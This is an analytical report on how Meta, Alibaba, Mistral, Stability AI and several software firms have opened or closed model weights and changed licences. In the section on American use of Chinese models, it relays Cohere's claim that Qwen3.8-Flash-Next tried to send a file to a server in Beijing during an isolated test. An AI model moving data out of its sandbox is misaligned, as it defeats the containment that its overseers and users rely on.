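On 2 September Meta released a new flagship, Muse Spark 1.3, which Wang called its biggest improvement yet. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta still planned to publish the weights of version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish those of 1.3. In October Meta introduced Muse Wonder, a stronger model, which it also kept closed. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on standard benchmarks and about level with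 the best models from OpenAI and Google.

On 15 October, three days after Muse Wonder, Meta published the promised weights under the name Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for any one piece of text. It accepts up to a million tokens (the units of text a model works on) at once. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of combined memory.

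Meta kept its promise, but it took 66 days, which is slow for "coming weeks". The delay made the promise less valuable, because in August Meta had offered what was then its best model, and by the time anyone could download it, Meta had released at least two better ones.

Extra safety training may explain part of the wait. Meta gave Muse Spark Open this training so that it would resist misuse without the filters around Meta's own services. Some observers suspected that the published model was really version 1.3, damaged by the training. Lambert thinks it much more likely that it was version 1.2, as promised, and that the training lowered its score on the Artificial Analysis index by only about one point. But waiting also protected Meta's sales, because by October its paying customers had something better to buy. The dates alone do not show whether safety or sales mattered more.

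By then Meta also had a reason to hurry, because the American start-up Reflection and the French company Mistral had just announced strong models. Lambert notes that Meta released its weights before either of them did.

Muse Spark Open was well ahead of earlier American open models. In Meta's tests, it scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of multi-step office work, while Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling scored 31.1. Muse Spark Open trailed the best Chinese open models at coding but beat them on a test of choosing and using software tools.

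### Why Meta came back

Zuckerberg publicly argued for open models on the grounds that wide access keeps any one company or government from controlling AI, and that American open models should be the best in the world. In October, Wang similarly predicted that open-source AI would dominate and said it should stay centred in the United States. According to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), he expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and thought that would be a good thing.

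Nolan suggested less lofty motives in August. Meta's recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, and open releases could help it regain momentum and reassure investors. They would also set Meta apart from its closed rivals and give it an argument for political support. The timing fits this explanation reasonably well, since Meta returned to open weights with an essay in which it asked Washington to remove obstacles for American open models.

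Kitson links the October release to the EU's AI Act, which exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties. This explanation is weaker because the exemption does not cover models that the law classes as a systemic risk, and a model with restrictions on its use would struggle to qualify as open source. Muse Glimmer, which is small and has a standard permissive licence, is a better candidate for the exemption.

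### The terms of Muse Spark Open

Meta says the new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Developers pay nothing to adapt the model or build it into their own software, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). But a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Products built on the model must carry the label "Built with Muse Spark Open", and the licence prohibits military and critical infrastructure uses.

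Lambert gives the revenue limit as $20 million a month, which would be twelve times as high as Riley's. Riley's version matches the annual limit in Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which Willison quotes.

Even on the more generous reading, this limit serves a different purpose from the one in Llama 2. The earlier limit stopped a few giant competitors from using Meta's model for free and affected almost no other company. The new one applies to companies that rent out the model, which could use Meta's weights to undercut Meta's own API. It covers even companies far too small to have worried Meta in 2023.

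Lambert, who has long criticised custom licences, objects that the conditions extend to the model's output and to models derived from it. Developers therefore can't be sure they can safely use Muse Spark Open to generate training data for other models. Llama 3.1's licence had largely settled that question in their favour. Lambert expects many people to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations, but a company with cautious lawyers may still prefer a model under a standard licence.

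### What happened to people who had built on Llama

Meta counted almost 350 million downloads of Llama models by August 2024 and more than 650 million by that December. The total passed a billion in March 2025 and reached 1.2 billion at the end of April, a few weeks after Llama 4 came out. In December 2024 Meta also reported that developers had published more than 85,000 variants on Hugging Face. The download counts show how widely the models spread, but not how many people depended on them, because one company's servers may download the same files thousands of times.

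None of those users lost their model when Meta kept Muse Spark closed. In August 2026, Meta's developer website still listed Llama 3 and Llama 4 alongside the Muse models, with documentation for both families.

They did stop getting better versions, because Meta went 16 months between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer without publishing a general-purpose language model that businesses could build on. Its researchers released some specialised models in that time, such as Code World Model, which was for non-commercial use. At the pace Mozilla estimates, the length of task that closed models can handle would have grown about 7.5 times over the same period.

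This hurt developers less if they could train their own models from scratch, which few of Llama's users could afford to do. The chipmaker Nvidia, for example, published Llama Nemotron Ultra in April 2025, which it had made by compressing and retraining the largest Llama 3.1 model. It trained its next generations from scratch, and by October 2026 Meta was listing Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the competitors of Muse Spark Open.

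Most Llama users could switch to another family of open models, and many did. By autumn 2025, Alibaba's Qwen had passed Llama in total Hugging Face downloads. The shift began before Meta closed anything. In January 2025, DeepSeek built six small models from existing open ones, basing two on Llama and four on Qwen. So Llama's loss of users was partly due to the quality of its competitors and disappointment over Llama 4, as well as Meta's silence afterwards.

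Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open give the remaining Llama users a successor from the same company. But Meta rebuilt the architecture and training for the Muse family, so developers who have fine-tuned Llama must repeat that work, as they would if they moved to another supplier. They must also choose between a 30-billion-parameter model with a permissive licence and a far larger one with a restrictive licence, whereas Llama 3.1 came in three sizes under the same terms.

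### The best model for sale, a weaker one for free

Wang described the new policy when Meta released Muse Spark Open. He said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives, according to Kitson, who cites Bloomberg. Zuckerberg had made a similar point in September, saying "It's not that everything we do is open source either" in the podcast interview that The Next Web reported.

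In the same interview he called it "quite dangerous" for laboratories to train more advanced models and not release them. Withholding the weights of Muse Wonder a few weeks later did not strictly contradict this, because he was objecting to models that the public cannot use at all. But openness meant more in his 2024 letter, which promised developers models that they could run, alter and keep, with no company able to change the terms. People who want Meta's strongest model now have to depend on Meta in the way he had resented depending on Apple.

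Meta's prices show why it might want to preserve that arrangement. Tunguz's *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs* describes a standard tier for Muse Spark 1.3 that charges $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. If Meta published the weights of version 1.3, hosting companies could offer the same model for less. Meta runs a smaller risk with version 1.2, and the licence lets it negotiate with the larger hosts.

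OpenAI had done something similar a year earlier with gpt-oss, but it designed gpt-oss to be a less capable model, while Meta opened a recent flagship after replacing it. Meta's approach is better for developers, provided that it continues. Wang used the word "generally," so Meta could still open a future flagship on the day it launches, or let the free model fall much further behind than it did in October.

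## Alibaba: closed Qwen flagships, then an open one

By October 2026 Meta was selling its best model and giving away a weaker one. Alibaba had divided its models similarly since January 2025, when it launched a line of large "Max" models available only through its apps and API. It published the weights of most other Qwen models, but in spring 2026 it began to withhold some of those too. In August it published the weights of a Max model for the first time.

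### How Qwen spread

Developers have adapted Qwen more than any other family of open models. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site, which are models made by fine-tuning, compressing or otherwise altering Qwen. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives and Meta's about 58,000. People had also downloaded Qwen models from the site about 2.045 billion times since January, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

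Alibaba's own totals include other download sites and are higher. The company counts more than 460 open models, 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads. Fortune (2026) reported that the 3 billion downloads came in six months, but China Daily gives 3 billion as the total since Qwen began. The longer period is more plausible because Qwen had already passed a billion downloads on Hugging Face by January (Jordamøn, *The open-source runway*, 2026).

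Hugging Face attributes Qwen's lead to frequent releases, a wide range of sizes and the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to a summary on news.baeke.info (2026). The range of sizes matters because developers mostly built on Qwen models with only a few billion weights.

Alibaba earns money from its free models through Alibaba Cloud. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has argued that developers who run small Qwen models on their own machines also need cloud computing for their finished products. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba Cloud's revenue from AI products grew at triple-digit rates for nine consecutive quarters. This growth fits Wu's argument but does not prove it, because demand for AI computing was rising everywhere, and a developer who starts with Qwen can rent computers from Amazon or Google instead.

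### What Alibaba closed, and when

Jordamøn dates Alibaba's turn away from open weights to September 2025, when it launched Qwen3-Max, its first trillion-weight model, as a closed model. But *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* notes that the earlier Max models were also closed. At about the same time, Alibaba released two new open families: Qwen3-VL, which reads images and video, and Qwen3-Omni, which also handles sound. Developers lost little without Qwen3-Max, because it scored slightly below a smaller open Qwen model on the Artificial Analysis index.

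The clearer change came in spring 2026. Within three days around the start of April, Alibaba launched an image generator, Qwen3.5-Omni and the coding model Qwen3.6-Plus without releasing the weights of any of them. Qwen3.5-Omni is the best evidence of a change in policy, because Alibaba had released the weights of its direct predecessor.

Alibaba had already made the same move from open to closed with its video models. It published Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2 under Apache 2.0, and people downloaded them more than 30 million times. It released Wan 2.5 in September 2025 only as a paid service, and as of April 2026 it had also kept versions 2.6 and 2.7 closed. More than 100 developers endorsed a GitHub post asking whether the company would release Wan 2.5's weights.

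Alibaba Cloud cited Hugging Face download figures to explain its decision not to publish Qwen3.5-Omni, as they showed that the Omni series was less popular with developers. Hwang, a reporter for the South Korean site DigitalToday, relayed this from the South China Morning Post. Low demand may well explain that decision, but it can't explain why the company closed Wan, which was popular.

Qwen researcher Chujie Zheng gave a different reason on X. He wrote that the team's top priority was always to build a flagship as good as any in the world, and that releasing smaller, less competitive models was not especially important or urgent. His reason explains why a busy team might delay a small release, but not why it would withhold the flagship.

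Reporters put more weight on money. Alibaba wants $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years, and Jordamøn argues that this target explains the shift. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* notes that Alibaba also began charging for its coding tool, Qwen Code, and that the Qwen team's leadership had changed. It infers that Alibaba now wanted its best models to make money rather than reach as many people as possible.

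Zhang Peng, the head of Z.AI, described a similar calculation more openly. He told investors that customers who had planned to run open models on their own servers were gradually moving to APIs, and that Z.AI no longer needed open source to become known abroad. The company still published GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence in June.

Alibaba's withholding of its flagship models in the spring did not visibly slow developers' work with Qwen. They added roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, according to the Hugging Face report, which Constellation Research quotes. While Alibaba withheld Qwen3.6-Max-Preview and then Qwen3.7-Max, it still published models in the sizes developers used most, including Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

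### Kimi K3 and the August release

Moonshot's Kimi K3, launched in mid-July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them at a time. Nusca (2026) wrote in *Is Alibaba’s Qwen3.8-Max China’s next top AI model?* that no model since DeepSeek's R1 had attracted so much attention worldwide.

Days later, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The company claimed only Anthropic's Fable 5 was better and said it would release the weights. It published no test results with the preview, as Constantin reported in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world’s No.2 AI model* (2026). Alibaba began selling access to the finished model, Qwen3.8-Max, at the start of August and published the weights soon afterwards. In independent tests, the model scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 more than Qwen3.7-Max and two fewer than Kimi K3.

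Alibaba's downloadable model has fewer features than the paid version. It works only with text, and users can't turn off the reasoning it writes out before each answer. It handles 262,144 tokens at once, which users can extend to about a million. The paid version also accepts images and video, can answer without reasoning first, handles a million tokens by default and has built-in tools. On the download page, Alibaba refers users to its cloud for these features.

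The custom licence resembles the MIT licence but has extra conditions for large businesses, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. Anyone whose use of the model reaches more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month must credit Qwen. Companies that sell access to the model, or build a coding assistant on it, need a separate licence once that business earns more than $50 million a year.

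These terms are looser for hosting companies than Moonshot's, which set the limit at $20 million. But the rule on coding assistants also protects Alibaba's own coding product, Qoder, and could affect companies that never rent out the model.

Most developers probably gained more from Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba published at the same time under Apache 2.0 with all its features. It can run on a consumer machine and scored 52 on the index, compared with 47 for Qwen3.7-Max, the closed flagship that Alibaba had launched about two months before Qwen3.8-Max.

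### Qwen4: the flagship closes again

Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed in November, and its launch post did not mention publishing the weights, according to a summary on a Korean programmers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba has since released the first of the smaller open models it promised, Qwen4-35B-A3B, under Apache 2.0. It accepts text, images and video, and can handle more than a million tokens of context, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

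Alibaba did not use the closure to raise prices. The price of a million output tokens fell from $7.50 with Qwen3.7-Max to $6 with Qwen3.8-Max and $4.50 with Qwen4-Max. Qwen4-Max uses fewer of its weights for each token, so it should be cheaper to run, and Alibaba also has to compete with other companies' cheap open models. But because the weights are private, no other company can offer Qwen4-Max at a lower price.

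Alibaba may have withheld Qwen4-Max for safety reasons, but the evidence is weak. Stan reports that Alibaba removed training data that would have made the model better at cyberattacks and trained it to give less help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) links the extra protections to concerns about cyberattacks using open-weight models. But leaving out dangerous training data makes a model safer to publish as well as to host. Alibaba did not say at the launch that the weights were still too dangerous to release.

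### Did rivals force Alibaba's hand?

When Alibaba (2026) announced Qwen3.8-Max, it gave no reason for opening the model. Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, attributes the change to DeepSeek and other Chinese companies that had won customers with cheap open models. In Lv's view, Alibaba gave up some potential API profit to gain influence over the AI agents developers would build.

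The dates fit this explanation. Alibaba kept Qwen3.7-Max closed, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 about two months later, and within days Alibaba promised to open Qwen3.8's weights. That was enough time to decide to publish the model, though not to build it. The pressure may also have started earlier, because Moonshot and Z.AI had been taking turns leading among open models while Alibaba kept its best ones closed. Meta's return to open weights in August came too late to explain Alibaba's promise in July.

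Politics may also explain the open release. Xi Jinping, China's leader, opened the conference where Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 and called for countries to "encourage open source and openness". Alibaba had an obvious interest in appearing to agree. But Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and argues that the Chinese government has not decided how to balance the two. The speech would have made an open release more welcome without requiring one.

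Alibaba may also have had unusually little to lose by releasing Qwen3.8's weights. The model was an enlarged version of the Qwen3.5 design, which Alibaba had already published, so the weights revealed few new engineering ideas to competitors. Alibaba redesigned much of the model for Qwen4, but it can hardly have withheld Qwen4-Max just to keep that design secret, because the small model it published less than three weeks later used the new architecture.

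Qwen4-Max is evidence against the theory that strong open rivals compel Alibaba to publish its models. Alibaba closed this flagship even though it was clearly still under pressure from Moonshot. In Alibaba's own charts, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Competition probably influenced the August decision, but it wasn't enough to produce a lasting policy.

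Internal records from before Kimi K3's launch would be the best evidence of whether it caused the reversal. If Alibaba had already decided to publish Qwen3.8, Kimi K3 was not the cause, although earlier open models might have been. Without such records, outsiders can only watch what Alibaba does next. The competitive explanation would be more convincing if Alibaba published Qwen4-Max after losing developers to an open rival. If it waited to publish the model until a successor was on sale, as Meta did with Muse Spark, that would suggest it was protecting sales of its newest model.

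### American companies on Chinese models

Chinese open models now have many American users. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on the trend, covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs found that start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. Their examples include Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

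These examples do not show what share of American companies depends on Chinese models. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated that 80 per cent of US start-ups using open models build on Chinese ones, and he put start-ups using open models at a minority. Jordamøn repeats the figure as if it covered all US start-ups. The evidence is firmer for large models, where Hugging Face's report found that most American open releases with more than 100 billion weights were adaptations of Chinese models.

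The legal software company Harvey had a strong financial reason to switch. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its service, fell from about 50 per cent at the start of 2026 to minus 50 per cent by June, as customers used its AI agents more and its bills for rented models rose. In August it released its own model, made by further training Kimi K3. After that and other changes, the margin turned positive again, according to Constantin's *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (2026). But Anthropic told investors that Harvey still needed Opus, Anthropic's closed model, for the hardest tasks.

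The House chairs call this reliance a security risk. Cohere, a Canadian developer that competes with Alibaba, said in October that the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. The chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing the models later would take years. Such a ban could force Harvey to choose between its Kimi-based model and government work.

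## Mistral and Stability AI: start-ups that opened first

Meta can pay for open models with income from advertising, and Alibaba with income from online shopping and cloud computing. Mistral AI in Paris and Stability AI in London had no such income. Both became famous by giving models away, and then had to find someone to pay for the next ones.

### Mistral's plan to hold back its best models

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked on Meta's first Llama. By June they had raised €105 million without a product. That month, *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* (Smith and Lewin, 2023) made public the memo they had used to pitch to investors.

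Mistral's founders wrote in a memo, reproduced in full in Jarvis's *Mistral.ai Strategic Memo*, that permissively licensed models would set the company apart from OpenAI, attract outside developers and help it hire researchers. They would balance this against their economic interests by "keeping the strongest and most specialised models reserved for negotiated access". Paying customers would still receive the weights of these models, so they could run them on their own machines.

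Mistral published its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence. It had 7.3 billion weights and beat the 13-billion version of Llama 2 on every benchmark Mistral (2023) reported. *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), a statement Mistral published the same day, committed the company to "release the strongest open models in parallel to developing our commercial offering". Mistral promised to lead among open models but did not promise to open its best work, and in the next sentence of the statement it announced proprietary models.

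Before it had any models, Mistral therefore planned to keep its strongest ones closed and gave investors a commercial reason for this. Developers could have read the plan three months before they downloaded Mistral 7B.

In the memo, the founders promised investors that they would release models in stages and ensure people used them only in ways that fitted Mistral's values. No developer can enforce such a limit on use after publishing a model's weights under Apache 2.0. Mistral also acknowledged that the chat version of its first model had no moderation mechanism.

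### Mistral Large and the Microsoft deal

In December 2023 Mistral raised another €385 million and published a second open model, Mixtral 8x7B. It also began selling access to a stronger model, Mistral Medium, only through its API. The next month an early version of one of its private models leaked online, and Mensch blamed a customer's over-enthusiastic employee. Giving weights to paying customers made such leaks more likely.

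Mistral's *Au Large* (2024) announced the company's new flagship model, Mistral Large, on 26 February 2024. Mistral offered the model through its own platform and Microsoft's Azure cloud, but did not publish the weights. Microsoft also gave Mistral access to its computing infrastructure and invested €15 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Now a Microsoft partner, Mistral AI challenges OpenAI with three new LLMs* (2024). The investment was small beside the €385 million, so the computing infrastructure and access to Azure's customers probably mattered more.

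Mistral's deal with Microsoft angered people who had seen the start-up as Europe's open alternative to OpenAI. Some members of the European Parliament were especially annoyed because Mistral had lobbied for lighter rules in the EU's AI Act a few months earlier. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of Mistral's founding advisers, and the French, German and Italian governments had opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. Critics complained that Mistral had presented itself as an independent European champion while preparing a partnership with Microsoft.

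Mensch answered that Mistral was still committed to open models and asked for patience. Microsoft is very unlikely to have caused the closure, because Mistral had been selling a closed model since December and had planned to since the spring of 2023.

### Weights to look at, weights to use

Mistral then tried publishing weights without giving businesses the right to use them. In May 2024 it introduced a "non-production" licence for Codestral, a model that writes code. On 24 July, the day after Meta released Llama 3.1, Mistral published the 123 billion weights of Large 2 under a research licence. Researchers could download, study and alter the model, but companies had to buy a licence to use it commercially.

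This arrangement suited customers that needed to keep data on their own machines, because they could test the model there before paying. It was less useful to the developers who had spread Mistral 7B, because they could no longer build a product on Mistral's best model for free. Almost all of them could build one on Llama 3.1 for free.

Mistral changed course again in January 2025, when it released Small 3 under Apache 2.0 and said it would gradually move its general-purpose models away from the research licence. *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025) reports that DeepSeek had just published R1 and that Mensch was soon promoting a renewed focus on open source as a way to compete with DeepSeek. Mistral also put up a billboard in Silicon Valley boasting that most of its models were "actually" open, a dig at Meta's licences.

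In May 2025, Mistral launched Medium 3 as a closed model. It hinted in the announcement that it would open a larger model after "the next few weeks" of work. Large 3 arrived almost seven months later, on 2 December, with 675 billion weights. heise's *Mistral 3* confirms that Mistral released the whole family, including Large 3, under Apache 2.0. Large 3 was the first Mistral Large model that any company could use for free.

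Writing for the European Open Source AI Index on the day of the release, Liesenfeld (2025) accused Mistral of "open-washing" because it called the models open source while keeping the training data private. He argued that outsiders cannot properly evaluate the models or check that they comply with the law without that data.

That same month, Mistral released another coding model, Devstral 2, under stricter terms. Despite its name, Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025) gives no rights to a company whose worldwide revenue exceeds $20 million a month.

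### The June 2026 promise and Large 4

In June 2026 Mensch said that Mistral's upcoming model and those after it would be open-weight. This went further than anything Mistral had said in 2023, when it reserved the option of withholding its best work. Mistral had already begun to move in this direction. Medium 3 had been closed, but after Large 3 the company published the weights of Medium 3.5 under a modified MIT licence with terms dated 28 April, according to ConductAtlas.

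Customers had a new reason to want such a promise that month, when the US government's order took Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said "business continuity" was the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and health care, who feared losing access to closed models. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that once the weights are public, "it's impossible to cut off access".

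Mistral previewed Large 4 through its API on 6 October and said it would publish the weights by the end of the month. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) gave the planned date as 27 October. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Between the preview and the release, Mistral trained the model further, which raised its score on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28 to 41 per cent.

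So Mensch kept the first part of his promise, and he did so with Mistral's current flagship rather than a superseded one like Muse Spark Open. The rest of the promise concerns models that Mistral has not released yet.

The licence, however, is stricter than the one for Large 3. A company may use Large 4 internally, alter it or build it into a product, whatever its revenue. But if the company or an affiliate sells access to models as a service, it needs a separate licence for any commercial use of Large 4, according to KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026). Mistral requires this of all such hosts, while Moonshot requires it only of those above a revenue threshold. It is also unclear which services Mistral's rule covers. It applies to those that give customers "meaningful control over the inputs", which might include a product with a free-form chat box.

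The rule protects the hosting service Mistral now sells. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia processors in its own European data centres and serves customers from the same infrastructure. It charges for a choice of processing region and for guaranteed service levels. Publishing the weights lets a bank test the model and trust that it won't disappear, while the licence stops other hosting companies from renting it out without a deal. When the weights came out, Mistral also cut its API price by about half, to $2.10 per million output tokens.

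Most customers need a host to run Large 4, because its standard version requires eight Nvidia B300 processors. Mistral 7B ran on an ordinary gaming computer, so a similar restriction would have earned the company little in 2023.

Mistral may also have found Large 4 easier to give away because it is well behind the best closed models. It scored 26 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, while the open models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 scored 32, and Google's and Anthropic's best models scored 59 and 58. These scores are not comparable with those given earlier for other models. Keeping the promise will be much harder if Mistral ever builds a model that customers can't match elsewhere.

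Large 4's strength in cybersecurity also raised a safety question. During the preview, Mistral gave security companies and state authorities a less restricted version to test. When it released the weights, Mistral reported that the model refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, more than any other open model it measured. But according to KIberblick, Mistral also acknowledged that the model might make attacks on other people's systems easier, and said it would strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. Attackers who already have the original weights can keep using them and have no reason to switch to the safer version.

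### Stable Diffusion: fame without much revenue

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded Stability AI. The company became known for Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. Researchers at LMU Munich and the start-up Runway developed the model, and Stability supplied the computing power. Stability published the weights on 22 August 2022 under a licence that allowed commercial use but banned a list of harmful uses.

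Stable Diffusion drew a lot of attention because OpenAI and Google had kept their best image generators closed. It ran on a good home graphics card, and within weeks volunteers had built easy-to-use programs around it. In October Stability raised $101 million at a valuation of about $1 billion.

Much of the money made with Stable Diffusion went to companies other than Stability AI. In late 2022 the phone app Lensa used the model to sell millions of dollars' worth of stylised portraits, and the licence did not require it to pay Stability. Stability could charge for its own image service, DreamStudio, but anyone with a suitable computer could make the same pictures for free.

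Stability did not fully control the model either. On 20 October 2022 Runway published version 1.5 itself. Stability asked Hugging Face to take it down, then withdrew the request. A month later Stability released version 2.0, after filtering sexual images out of its training data. Many users disliked the results and stayed with 1.5. Runway deleted its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people put their own copies online.

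### The membership and the protest over Stable Diffusion 3

Stability's costs soon far exceeded its income. Forbes reported that the company expected $11 million in revenue for 2023, against $99 million for computing and $54 million for wages and other operating costs.

In late 2023 Stability AI began releasing new models for non-commercial use only, and in December it introduced a paid membership for commercial users. Companies with less than $1 million in annual revenue paid $20 a month, and larger ones negotiated a price. The older Stable Diffusion models kept their original licences, so businesses could keep using SDXL, the main version from July 2023, without paying.

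Stability would have needed 412,500 members paying $20 a month to cover its expected computing bill for 2023. Larger companies would pay more, but membership fees were unlikely to cover the bill soon.

Mostaque resigned in March 2024, around the time several of the researchers behind Stable Diffusion left. The Information reported that Stability AI lost more than $30 million on less than $5 million of revenue in the first quarter of that year, and that it owed close to $100 million to cloud providers and others.

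Stability published the weights of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on 12 June 2024. They were free for non-commercial use, but professional users again had to pay. Users were angry about the terms and about the model's quality, since it often produced grotesquely deformed people. Civitai, the largest site for sharing Stable Diffusion variants, temporarily banned everything based on the new model. Its operators feared that the unclear licence might give Stability power over variants, and even over other models trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.

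Stability relaxed its terms under pressure on 5 July. Under its new Community License, individuals and companies with annual revenue below $1 million can use the models commercially for free, and larger companies must buy a licence. Stability also promised not to make people delete images or variants they had made lawfully and within the terms. It admitted that Stable Diffusion 3 Medium had not met users' standards, and in October it released the better version 3.5 under the same licence.

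The protest worked because users had alternatives. They could keep using SDXL, and on 1 August former Stability researchers launched a rival, FLUX.1, through their new company, Black Forest Labs. Many users switched to it. The creator of Pony Diffusion, a popular SDXL variant, had failed to get a commercial licence for Stable Diffusion 3 and based the next version on AuraFlow, an Apache-licensed model from another start-up.

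Like Stability before it, Black Forest Labs restricted access to its best models. It sold the strongest version of FLUX.1 only through an API, released a second version for non-commercial use, and put only the fastest version under Apache 2.0.

Stability survived because a group of investors that included Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, put in about $80 million in June 2024. Suppliers reportedly forgave about $100 million of debt and released the company from $300 million of future commitments. Under a new chief executive, Prem Akkaraju, Stability focused on large entertainment and advertising companies, and in 2025 it announced partnerships with Electronic Arts, Warner Music and the advertising group WPP.

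### Customers who would pay

Financial pressure explains Stability's charges well, since the company introduced them when it was running out of money, but it explains Mistral's decisions less well. Mistral closed its best models in the months after raising €385 million, and it opened Large 3 three months after raising €1.7 billion, most of it from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, according to Sacra's *Mistral*. The money may have made an open flagship easier to afford. But Mistral still had far less money than its American rivals, and competition from DeepSeek and other open models had made it harder to sell a closed model.

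The two companies also had different users. Stability's were largely hobbyists and small studios who ran the model at home and didn't want to pay anyone. Mistral's customers included the insurer Axa and the equipment maker Cisco, which wanted to run models themselves for privacy and control but would still pay for help and reliable service. Mensch told Goldman in March 2025 that Mistral's revenue had grown 25-fold in a year, though he did not give the starting figure.

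European politics also helped Mistral. Goldman describes growing demand for "sovereign AI" that would free European countries from relying on American or Chinese systems, and Mensch reported a sharp rise in European business early in 2025. Open weights make that pitch more convincing because a government can keep its own copy of the model. None of Stability's licence changes was obviously linked to European policy.

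Mistral's new licence limits the independence that the company is selling. A European cloud company must get Mistral's permission before renting Large 4 to a government ministry.

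## Software companies that changed their open-source licences

Software companies introduced similar rules years before Mistral restricted who could rent out Large 4. MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis each built a business around programs that anyone could use, change and sell. Between 2018 and 2024, all four moved new versions to licences meant to stop competitors from selling them as a service. Elastic and Redis later offered an open-source licence again.

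### Who can change a licence

A program's copyright owner sets the licence terms for each new version. Earlier versions keep their old licence, as with AI models, and Redis (2024) told users this when it changed its terms.

Outside programmers who contribute code to a project usually keep the copyright in it, so the company needs permission to publish that code under different terms. Permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 and BSD already give everyone that permission, but copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a changed version to keep it under the same licence. MongoDB and HashiCorp used copyleft licences, so they needed extra rights from their outside contributors before they could switch.

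HashiCorp got these rights through an agreement that all contributors had to sign before it would accept their code. *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF* (Edge, 2023) quotes the main clause, which gives HashiCorp a perpetual and irrevocable right to distribute each contribution and license it to others. The agreement's introduction originally said its purpose was to keep the projects under free and open-source licences. But the introduction's statement was not part of the legal terms, and HashiCorp later changed the wording to "source code-available licenses".

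Linux has no such agreement. Tens of thousands of people and companies own parts of its code, so nobody could realistically get permission from them all to change the licence. Edge concludes that a project controlled by one company through a contributor agreement stays open only as long as that suits the company.

### MongoDB, 2018

On 16 October 2018 MongoDB moved the free edition of its database from the AGPL, a strict copyleft licence, to the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which it had written. Under the AGPL, a company that modifies a program and lets others use it over a network must publish its modified version. The SSPL goes much further by requiring a company that offers the program as a service to publish all the software it uses to run that service, including its monitoring, backup and hosting tools. Few cloud providers would publish all of that, so in practice the SSPL keeps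 most of them from offering the database as a service.

MongoDB's co-founder Eliot Horowitz complained that cloud vendors could "capture all of the value while contributing little back to the community" (MongoDB, 2018). The company said it had spent about $300 million on research and development over a decade. It also wrote in its *Server Side Public License FAQ*, "Obviously, this new license helps our business".

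From the day MongoDB announced the change, new releases and new bug fixes for old versions came under the SSPL, though users could keep the old versions they had under the AGPL. Zaitsev (2018), in *Percona Statement on MongoDB Community Server License Change*, accepted that MongoDB was within its rights but called the lack of notice disrespectful to users. Percona, Zaitsev's company, sells support for MongoDB databases.

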